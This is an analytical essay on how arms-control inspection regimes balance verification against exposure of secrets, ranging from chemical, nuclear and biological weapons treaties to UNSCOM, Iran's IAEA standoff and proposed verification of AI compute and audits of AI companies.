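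A country facing a challenge inspection gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. It may propose a different boundary for the site, but must record the vehicles that leave in the meantime. It has to let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Under managed access, it can then limit what they see. It may restrict chemical analysis to a yes-or-no test for listed chemicals, so that a sample does not reveal a company's formula. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the doubt another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting the team look in from the doorway.

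Letting inspectors enter a few rooms chosen at random limits what the host must reveal without telling a cheater which rooms will be skipped. Suppose a building has ten rooms and the inspectors may enter three. If the banned work occupies one room, they have a 30 per cent chance of finding it. If it occupies two, the chance rises to 53 per cent. An innocent host reveals the contents of only three rooms. The method works best against large violations and poorly against a small laboratory, which may be enough to make a chemical weapon.

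A government that fears exposure would find it hard to get its allies to block an inspection, because the OPCW's Executive Council has only 12 hours after receiving the request to do so and needs a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, and abstentions and absences in effect help the inspection proceed. The council may block only a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. If it later finds that the accuser abused the procedure, it can consider making the accuser pay, which gives members some protection against requests meant to uncover their secrets.

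The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against it.

A trial inspection can show whether covering sensitive items and choosing rooms at random protects a factory's secrets, but not whether a hostile government would believe inspectors who had seen three rooms out of ten.

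### Better analysis, more detection and more disclosure

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies these lessons to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of compute, and a joint technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. The agreement would aim to give each side warning of what the other was doing, without requiring either to stop developing AI.

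Limits on compute are hard to classify under Vaynman and Volpe's scheme. A large training cluster is easier to monitor than an algorithm, but the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors who examine its chips and network traffic could learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power and which sites do secret work.

Daley argues that AI makes the exposure worse, because the analysis that finds a hidden training run can also extract secrets from records that seem harmless. Repeated confirmations that a laboratory is within the limit, with no other detail, may reveal the timing of its experiments. Records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is, especially when an analyst combines them with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. A rival can also store the records and reexamine them years later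 with better systems.

He expects a cycle. A government that fears such inferences restricts the data it hands over, which makes the other side less certain of its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the original fear. A stronger monitoring system can therefore make a deal harder to reach.

Whether it does depends on which effect grows faster. In the simplified example, exposure costs 50*m*. Suppose better analysis doubles each visit's chance of detection and triples the cost of what the visit reveals. The cost for a given chance of detection then rises to 75*m*, and no workable deal remains. If the cost of each visit rises by only half instead, the cost for the same chance of detection falls to 37.5*m*, and the range of workable deals widens. Daley gives good reasons to expect both effects but does not measure their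 relative size.

The main reply to worries about secrecy is that a well-designed inspection can prove compliance without revealing other information. Baker argues that privacy-preserving chip inspections could largely address these worries. He adds that states have tolerated serious exposure before, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Some of the tools look close to practical use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on AI verification, reports that proving which version of a model is running appeared feasible with current methods. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording a data centre's traffic and then testing random samples on computers cut off from any network.

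Daley accepts part of this reply. He wants the inspected side to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls "filterability". He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but thinks no one has yet shown that a whole regime could withstand a hostile state. A privacy-preserving check can limit what its own output reveals, but not what an intelligence agency learns by combining that output with satellite images and other sources.

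Even a tool that only partly separates detection from disclosure could be enough. In the example, a deal becomes possible once the cost of exposure falls below about 67*m*. Lowering the cost further would also help a deal withstand the political pressure that Daley describes. If opponents raised the required chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.45, a deal with an exposure cost of 50*m* would fail, while one with a cost of 40*m* would survive.

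## Reciprocity and the states that exempt themselves

An inspection that exposes secrets is easier to accept when the other side has to expose its own. Reciprocity means that those who inspect are open to the same inspection. It gives both sides the same rights, but their burdens can still be very different. The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other on the same terms, but the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

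The Chemical Weapons Convention also applies one rule with unequal effects. For chemical plants in the less sensitive categories, the most visits a country can receive in a year is

3 + 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20.

A country with 100 sites can receive eight visits, and a country with 1,000 can receive 20. A plant in the smaller industry may therefore be four times as likely to be inspected.

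Critics of unequal regimes, who are mostly concerned with rights, argue that a regime loses support if the states that designed it exempt themselves. Beetham's account of legitimacy gives a reason to expect this, because a government has trouble presenting inspection as a common interest while refusing it at home. If the critics are right, unequal regimes should lead states to stay out, leave, refuse stricter checks or copy the exemption. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

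### A Soviet team in Utah

When Soviet negotiators accepted inspections in the INF talks, they demanded that every provision apply equally to the United States. The American post at Votkinsk therefore had a Soviet counterpart at a missile plant in Magna, Utah, where a team of 22 men arrived on 2 July 1988. The inspectors at each site could patrol the perimeter, run monitoring equipment, watch the exits and inspect railcars leaving the plant.

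FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* reports that in the first weeks at the plant, the American commanders met frequently with its officials, and equal treatment of the two teams was a significant issue. Soviet officials kept bringing up how their colleagues in Utah were getting on. When the American commanders returned to Washington, they often flew to Magna, Utah, to see for themselves, according to FAS. Each government was both host and guest, so it had an obvious reason not to obstruct the other's inspectors.

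INF inspections ran for their full thirteen years, and the United States carried out 540 of them, according to an official's speech published by the State Department's International Information Programs. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* explains that resident monitoring stopped at midnight on 31 May 2001, although the treaty itself had no end date. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, neither side had inspection rights left to settle the matter.

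Rivals seem to agree to tolerate each other's monitoring only in two-party treaties. In the 33 treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, ten clauses forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and sensors, and seven forbid hiding things from them. All 17 clauses are in two-party treaties.

### How New START's inspections ended

New START's inspections were mutual too. Its predecessor assigned a fixed number of warheads to each launcher, but New START counted the warheads actually deployed and let inspectors check the count on site, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The two sides had carried out 328 inspections when they agreed to pause them in 2020.

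Russia and the United States never agreed on who prevented inspections under the New START treaty from resuming. Russia halted inspections in August 2022. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 because the United States was demanding inspections in Russia while Russia could not carry out its own in America. Russian officials blamed the flight bans and visa rules that followed the invasion of Ukraine. The United States replied that these did not stop Russian inspectors from coming.

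The complaint was convenient for a government at war. Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that President Putin also wanted France and Britain brought into arms control talks and an end to American support for Ukraine. Still, the dispute exposed a weakness of mutual inspection. Inspectors with equal treaty rights need visas and flights, which either government can block for unrelated reasons.

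Each side then responded to the other's refusals with refusals of its own. The United States withheld its treaty data and denied Russia inspections of American bases, according to NTI, a research group on nuclear and biological threats. Wasil and colleagues note that it also revoked the Russian inspectors' visas.

Either party can end a mutual inspection regime. Suppose each government has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing access in any year. One-way inspections then have a 51 per cent chance of lasting thirteen years, while mutual inspections, which depend on both governments, have a 26 per cent chance. Reciprocity therefore makes a regime last longer only if the prospect of losing the right to inspect the other side roughly halves each government's chance of withdrawing. Reciprocity may well have had this effect at Votkinsk. By 2022, however, Russian leaders seem to have cared less about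 visiting American bases than about keeping Americans away from theirs.

Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits, and they kept notifying each other of missile launches. But without inspectors the United States could only estimate what Russia was doing. In January 2025 the State Department said Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number.

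In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently did not respond before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*. Twelve days later a senior State Department official denied any informal agreement to keep the limits, RFE/RL's *New START* reports.

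Trump wants a new treaty to include China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has little reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. Mutual inspection would probably also be riskier for China, since a small arsenal is easier to destroy once an enemy knows where it is. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and pledged dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

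### Why most states accept unequal nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal by design. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member must put all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection. The five promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

All five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have volunteered some civilian plants for inspection, but they can leave out anything that matters to their security. President Johnson made the American offer in 1967, when West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear firms at a disadvantage. The offer addressed this concern while keeping inspectors out of weapons plants.

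Although the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts some nuclear-armed states from the inspections it requires of other members, about 190 states have joined it, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The states that accept inspection get several things in return.

The most valuable evidence a state gets from inspections is probably about its neighbours. Few governments expect a nuclear attack from all five of the recognised powers, but many worry about a neighbouring rival. The states without nuclear weapons have something close to reciprocity among themselves, because they are all under the same rule. Each accepts inspectors and learns whether the others are complying.

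States that accept inspections also get IAEA support for peaceful nuclear energy, which Wasil and colleagues list among the incentives for joining such agreements. Exporters generally sell reactors and fuel only to states whose nuclear material is under safeguards. Members also have some influence over the IAEA. Of the 35 seats on its Board, 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, including some without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Canada, and the members elect the other 22. The United States has also promised to protect many of the richest members, which makes a bomb of their own less useful.

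A state that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up little by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty's high membership is only weak evidence that states accept unequal rules. India refused the treaty as discriminatory and built a bomb. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. These are only four states, but they are among those the treaty most needed to restrain. Inequality was not the main reason in every case, since Pakistan was responding to India, and Israel to its Arab neighbours.

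Members angry about the slow pace of disarmament have generally protested without weakening the inspections. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. It requires its members to keep the IAEA safeguards they already have.

### Brazil's covered centrifuges and a neighbours' agency

Inequality has done more damage when inspectors have asked for more access. In 2004, Brazil was preparing to enrich uranium at Resende. It used panels to hide its centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, from IAEA inspectors. Brazil said it was protecting a trade secret. The inspectors wanted to be sure that no hidden piping could be used to divert uranium or enrich it further.

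The two sides settled late that year on a form of managed access. Most of each machine stayed covered, but the inspectors got access to the pipes and valves around it to check what went in and came out. Some foreign analysts suspected that Brazil was hiding where its design came from. Whether or not they were right, secrecy explains the panels better than resentment of the nuclear powers does.

Brazil openly cites inequality in refusing the Additional Protocol, the voluntary supplement that widens inspectors' access. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy rules out any new restrictions under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear powers make progress on their own disarmament. Egypt has likewise linked its refusal to Israel's absence from the treaty.

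Brazil has other motives. Its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and the protocol could bring inspectors closer to that programme. It is hard to know whether Brazil would change its mind if the five disarmed. But it loses little by refusing the protocol, because fuel, technical help and a chance of a Board seat all come with the basic treaty. A reluctant government can cite inequality as a respectable reason to refuse, and the IAEA has little to offer in reply.

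Brazil accepted foreign inspectors when the arrangement was mutual. In the 1970s and 1980s Brazil and Argentina both ran secret enrichment programmes, and both rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory. Their civilian presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants in 1987. In 1991 the two countries founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. An agreement signed later that year brought in the IAEA, which inspects alongside ABACC and draws its own conclusions. The two countries joined the unequal treaty only afterwards, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

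The order of events suggests that inspecting each other made the treaty easier to accept. However, both countries were also returning to democracy and giving up their rivalry in those years, so the change can't be credited to ABACC alone. Two neighbouring governments that both dislike outside demands may also inspect each other too leniently. Nevertheless, in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates exporting states' rules, accepted a regional arrangement of this kind as a provisional substitute for the Additional Protocol when a country wants to buy enrichment technology. That removed one of the few penalties for refusing the protocol.

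### American exemptions from chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no privileged class of members, but the United States created a privilege for itself in the 1998 law that implemented the convention domestically. Under the U.S. Code, the president may refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. Samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not be sent to a laboratory abroad.

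The same law requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection when the site's owner does not consent. This gives owners the protection Americans have against other searches, but it could block an inspection that no member may refuse under the convention. The law's limit of 20 routine visits a year, by contrast, matches the convention's maximum.

Congress wanted to protect military secrets and confidential business information, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The convention's supporters had hoped to revise the provisions in negotiations between the House and the Senate, but never got the chance because Congress put the bill unchanged into a large spending act.

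The analyst Amy Smithson argued in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology while the bill was pending, that the exemptions were unnecessary because the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had already accepted the convention's safeguards for secrets. Inspectors bring their own instruments, so she expected them to need an outside laboratory only rarely, but she thought that in those cases the laboratory's analysis might determine whether a country had cheated. Her main worry was that other governments would use the same loopholes to refuse inspections that the United States had requested.

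Nobody can yet say whether she was right about refusals, because no state has used the challenge inspection. The exemption may be part of the reason. The United States is one of the members most able to gather evidence for a request, but if it made one and the target responded with its own, the American president would have to admit the inspectors or become the first leader to refuse them.

### The biological weapons protocol

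In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to give it the inspection system it lacked, with declarations, regular visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that an American review had found 37 problems with the draft.

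The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the visits would catch almost nobody. He explained that a chemical weapons plant needs recognisable equipment, whereas almost any sizeable biology laboratory could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant facilities. States would declare only some of their sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those. If states declared 5 per cent of relevant sites and inspectors visited a tenth of these each year, a relevant site picked at random would have a one in 200 chance of a visit that year. A government with something to hide would use an undeclared site, which would get no regular visits. Mahley added that most visits would take place in the countries least likely to be cheating.

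He also objected to what inspections would expose. The United States would have had the most to lose, because its biodefence programme was the most extensive that any participant had described. Even a plant's capacity or the layout of ordinary equipment could reveal a company's market and production advantages. Firms could cover sensitive items during a visit, but rivals might then present the covers as evidence of guilt. Finally, some delegations wanted the protocol to dissolve existing export control groups, and the United States refused to consider this.

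The American drug industry also worried about protecting secrets. Its trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, had opposed routine visits since the 1990s and would accept inspections only where there was a specific suspicion. The chemical industry, by contrast, had supported ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The two industries differed partly because a visitor to a drug plant might need only a single swab to steal the microbe on which the company's process depends.

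By the time Mahley spoke, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed the draft protocol as the basis for a final agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. The Acronym Institute reported that the European Union and its associated states rejected the American view that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Two weeks before the US rejection, which is the subject of Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the former US ambassador James Leonard conceded at a congressional hearing that the protocol was imperfect but said that completing it would improve American security. Secretary of State Colin Powell maintained that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected it too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in that administration, replied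 that it would have "embraced" the protocol.

Mahley's case against routine visits is strong because these visits were unlikely to uncover a hidden programme. His case against the whole protocol is weaker because it also provided for investigations when there was reason for suspicion. However, general statements of support for the draft did not mean the remaining disputes were close to settlement. Mahley quoted one delegation that, in the same week, still wanted to delete the references to protecting trade secrets.

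The United States did not ask for an exemption this time. The protocol would have applied the same rules to everyone, which would have placed an especially heavy burden on the United States because it had the most biodefence work to protect. Whitehair and Brugger report that most countries were unwilling to go on negotiating without the United States, even though it was the only one at the talks that did not support the protocol. Their account is some of the best evidence that a regime loses support when a powerful state rejects it.

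Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members of the convention set up a working group to strengthen it. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had settled nearly all of the passage on what future discussions of verification might cover. Adopting the report would therefore lead to more talks about inspections but would not give inspectors the right to visit anyone.

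The draft reflects the old disagreements. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", while India wanted any verification to apply to all members in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates were also still divided over how far states may restrict transfers of biological materials and technology.

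The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. The group decides by consensus, and members are not bound by the passages already agreed until they adopt the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could implode without an agreement and that members would not repeat the work.

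## Whom inspectors serve and how their findings are used

Even when the same rules apply to every member, an inspected government wants to know whom the inspectors work for and who will read their notes. Inspector independence means that nobody with a stake in the result can give the inspectors orders, pick them for their loyalties or stop their pay. A purpose limit is a rule that inspectors, and anyone they report to, may use what they learn from an inspection only for that inspection's purpose.

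Consent weakens if inspectors lose their independence or if limits on the use of their findings fail. If inspectors depend on an interested party, people doubt the findings, and an innocent government can no longer clear its name by cooperating. If a purpose limit fails, the findings may still be accurate, but by cooperating the inspected side reveals things it never agreed to reveal, such as its president's movements. A working purpose limit eases the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between openness and security, because it reduces the harm that exposure can do to the inspected side.

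### Who inspects under arms treaties

Most arms inspectors are not independent in this sense, because they work for one of the treaty's members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that two-party treaties rely almost entirely on such inspectors. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at 99 compliance mechanisms, using data from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. In treaties with many members, a body created by the treaty runs 26 per cent of the mechanisms, an outside body runs 21 per cent, and the members' own officers run the rest.

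Governments rely more on institutions when one member accuses another. Institutions run nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the data, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. On paper, challenge mechanisms therefore make up over 40 per cent of those run by institutions and about 5 per cent of those run by members.

A government can tolerate a rival's officers carrying out a routine count, especially if it may send its own officers in return. It has less reason to let the rival judge an accusation the rival has made. Chennery and colleagues likewise conclude that an institution's credibility matters most in adversarial cases. However, the sample of challenge inspections is small, and it counts provisions for them rather than actual visits. The best-known of these provisions, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, has never led to a visit.

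### UNSCOM and American intelligence

The weapons inspectors in Iraq formally belonged to the United Nations but depended on governments for almost everything. The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991 through Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM was to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

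UNSCOM had powers that few inspectors have had. Iraq had to declare its sites, but UNSCOM could inspect any others it chose, and in August 1991 the Security Council passed a further resolution demanding unrestricted access to buildings, records and vehicles. The Council would lift its embargo on Iraqi oil only once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed, so the inspectors' reports affected most of the country's income. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

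Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying their salaries. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane, and several governments, including Israel's, gave it intelligence about where to look. UNSCOM had little alternative in 1991, because the UN had no satellites and the few governments with experts who could recognise a hidden weapons plant were mostly hostile to Iraq.

By 1996, UNSCOM was listening to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units to find out how they were moving documents and equipment ahead of inspections. This served its mandate, but the listening equipment and much of the analysis came from governments with other reasons to listen, since some of the same units guarded Saddam Hussein. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States had wanted inspectors to find out where Saddam was.

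In January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq. In March the Post described a separate operation, unknown to UNSCOM, in which American agents hid listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and intercepted Iraqi military communications for three years. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM but said the purpose was disarmament. Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekéus, denied letting any government use the commission for spying.

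UNSCOM's own eavesdropping made it dependent on governments with their own interests. The hidden equipment violated the limit on what inspections could be used for, and honest inspectors could not have prevented this because they did not know about the equipment.

### Iraq's obstruction and the change to UN staff

Iraq obstructed inspectors long before any of this eavesdropping, so spying can't have been the original reason for its resistance. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who had caught trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium. That September, Iraq held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days to recover documents the inspectors had found. It denied until July 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

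The inspections had ended three weeks before the first newspaper reports appeared, so the reports were not the cause either. Iraq stopped cooperating on 31 October 1998, then backed down under the threat of bombing. In December, Butler reported that it was still obstructing his teams. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before American and British forces began four days of air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

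The reports did make Iraq's old complaint about spying more believable. Iraq had expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in 1997, and in January 1998 it blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine, whom it called a spy. Most outsiders had seen the complaint as an excuse, and after the reports it still looked like one, though partly true.

The damage was greatest in the Security Council, where Russia or China could veto any plan to send inspectors back. Both governments had already criticised Butler, and the reports of spying gave them a strong argument against restoring UNSCOM. The spying therefore helps explain why the Council did not send the same inspectors back, but obstruction is the better explanation for Iraq's refusals.

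In December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstained. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, so the UN Charter barred them from taking instructions from any government. They were paid from Iraqi oil revenue under UN control. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's Swedish chairman, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give any in return. One drawback of the change was that UNMOVIC had to train new inspectors, while many experienced ones stayed with their governments.

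Greater independence did not persuade Iraq to admit inspectors. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years and admitted it in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. UNMOVIC then carried out about 700 inspections in less than four months, with far less obstruction than UNSCOM had met. It found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned weapons programmes, and the American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles. UNMOVIC's independent staff had produced accurate findings, but they could not make the United States accept them because it had already decided on war.

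### The removal of the OPCW's director

UN-style contracts protect inspectors less if a powerful member can dismiss their chief. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. Members unanimously reappointed him in 2000 for a term that would have lasted until 2005. In early 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, demanded that he leave.

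American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging the OPCW's money, demoralising its staff and taking initiatives without consulting members. He said they really objected to his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Iraq had joined, OPCW inspectors would have gone there, and a war would have been harder to justify. The OPCW did have a financial crisis, though late payments by members, including the United States, had contributed to it.

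A motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the Executive Council in March. The United States then called a special conference of all members, which dismissed him in April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions were not counted in calculating the required two-thirds majority, so fewer than half of the governments taking part were able to remove him.

Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In 2003 the tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation. It reasoned that officials whom members can dismiss at will are open to political pressure. By then another director was in office, and Bustani did not get his job back.

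Bustani's removal did not visibly weaken support for the convention, which has gained almost 50 members since. Its main effect may have been on later directors, who learned what could happen if they displeased Washington, but nobody can measure its influence on them. It also gave the OPCW's critics an example to cite. In 2020, when Russia was disputing the OPCW's findings on Syria, Russia invited Bustani to address the Security Council, and Western members blocked him from speaking.

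### Iran's access under the nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under the deal, the IAEA could visit the main enrichment plants daily, monitor enrichment electronically, and watch the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally.

The Iran nuclear deal addressed the inspectors' loyalties and the use of their access. Iran would generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans. Requests for access could not be aimed at interfering with Iran's military or national security. But if Iran and the IAEA disagreed about a visit, a commission of eight members could settle the matter by five votes, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together held five.

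The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began exceeding them a year later. In November 2020 gunmen killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran's parliament responded with a law to cut back inspections unless sanctions ended. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Cameras kept recording for a time, but the IAEA could not see the footage. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras after the agency's Board criticised it.

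Iran had complained for years about leaks from the IAEA. In January 2012, after a bomb killed an official of the Natanz enrichment plant, an Iranian diplomat told the Security Council that the man had recently met IAEA inspectors. The diplomat offered no proof that the inspectors had passed on the man's name. Still, the accusation shows how such killings weakened Iran's trust that inspection findings would be used only for their intended purpose, since the government could not tell whether its enemies' information came from spies or inspectors.

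### From the strikes of 2025 to the deadlock of 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, of preparing the way for the attack with his report. Grossi replied that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb and that no one should ever attack nuclear sites. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency and required the national security council to approve any inspection. A September agreement to resume inspections collapsed within weeks.

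The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the fighting hit more nuclear facilities. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two months later Grossi told the Board that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

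Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. If enriched further, it would be enough for as many as ten bombs. IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to check such material every month. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes another gap, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the agency about in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

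Iran gives several reasons for keeping inspectors out:

- President Trump keeps threatening new attacks on its nuclear sites. In September Iran called normal inspections under such conditions "materially impracticable", according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster.
- Others may misuse what inspectors learn. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme, and in a letter to the IAEA Iran stressed the need for confidentiality.
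- The agency has not condemned the strikes. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, rules out inspections until it does, Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) reports.
- Those who started the war should answer for its effects. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador Reza Najafi says that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect.

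Iran adds that it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but says it cannot confirm that declared material has not been diverted. It is ready to return at short notice and suggests starting with gradual technical steps. In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents a visit to the bombed sites.

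Iran's fear for the uranium is reasonable even if every inspector is honest. To verify the stockpile, inspectors have to learn where it is. The IAEA reports on Iran to its member states, including the United States and Israel. The Associated Press saw the agency's confidential November report the day it went out. So the agency's routine reports could reveal more than is safe for Iran.

But Iran had cut back inspections four years before the strikes, and there is no public evidence that the bombers relied on the agency's data. The main enrichment plants had been public knowledge for years. A government planning a bomb would also hide its uranium. The visit to Bushehr fits either motive, because the plant's reactor runs on low-enriched Russian fuel of little use for weapons. An offer to measure the uranium without reporting its location would help distinguish between the two motives. If Iran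 mainly fears an attack, it has good reason to accept.

### AI companies that hire their own auditors

AI companies are now choosing their first official auditors. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

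In December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim to have an independent committee of their board meet by 31 January to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the published deadlines requires a company to release its auditor's findings.

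An auditor whom a company selects and pays has a reason to avoid reporting bad news about it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 factories in Gujarat, India. The factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half the factories, the researchers chose the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other engineers to repeat some measurements. At those factories, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and pollution fell too.

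The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. It also concerned pollution, which has legal limits and can be measured with standard instruments. Engineers have no comparable instrument for deciding whether an AI system is safe, so a friendly auditor has more room to judge generously and a second opinion is harder to interpret.

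Anthropic has promised more access than the accord requires. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the company would give outside evaluators desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that they could publish their main findings, including what access they did not get, without Anthropic's editorial control. The right to publish makes it harder to hide a bad result. But Anthropic chooses whom to invite, and it could withdraw its promise more easily than a law could be repealed.

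### Attacks on the evaluators

Evaluators can come under suspicion even if they refuse AI companies' money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, says it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. But critics have attacked it and other evaluators for ties to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people worried about AI catastrophe. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies.

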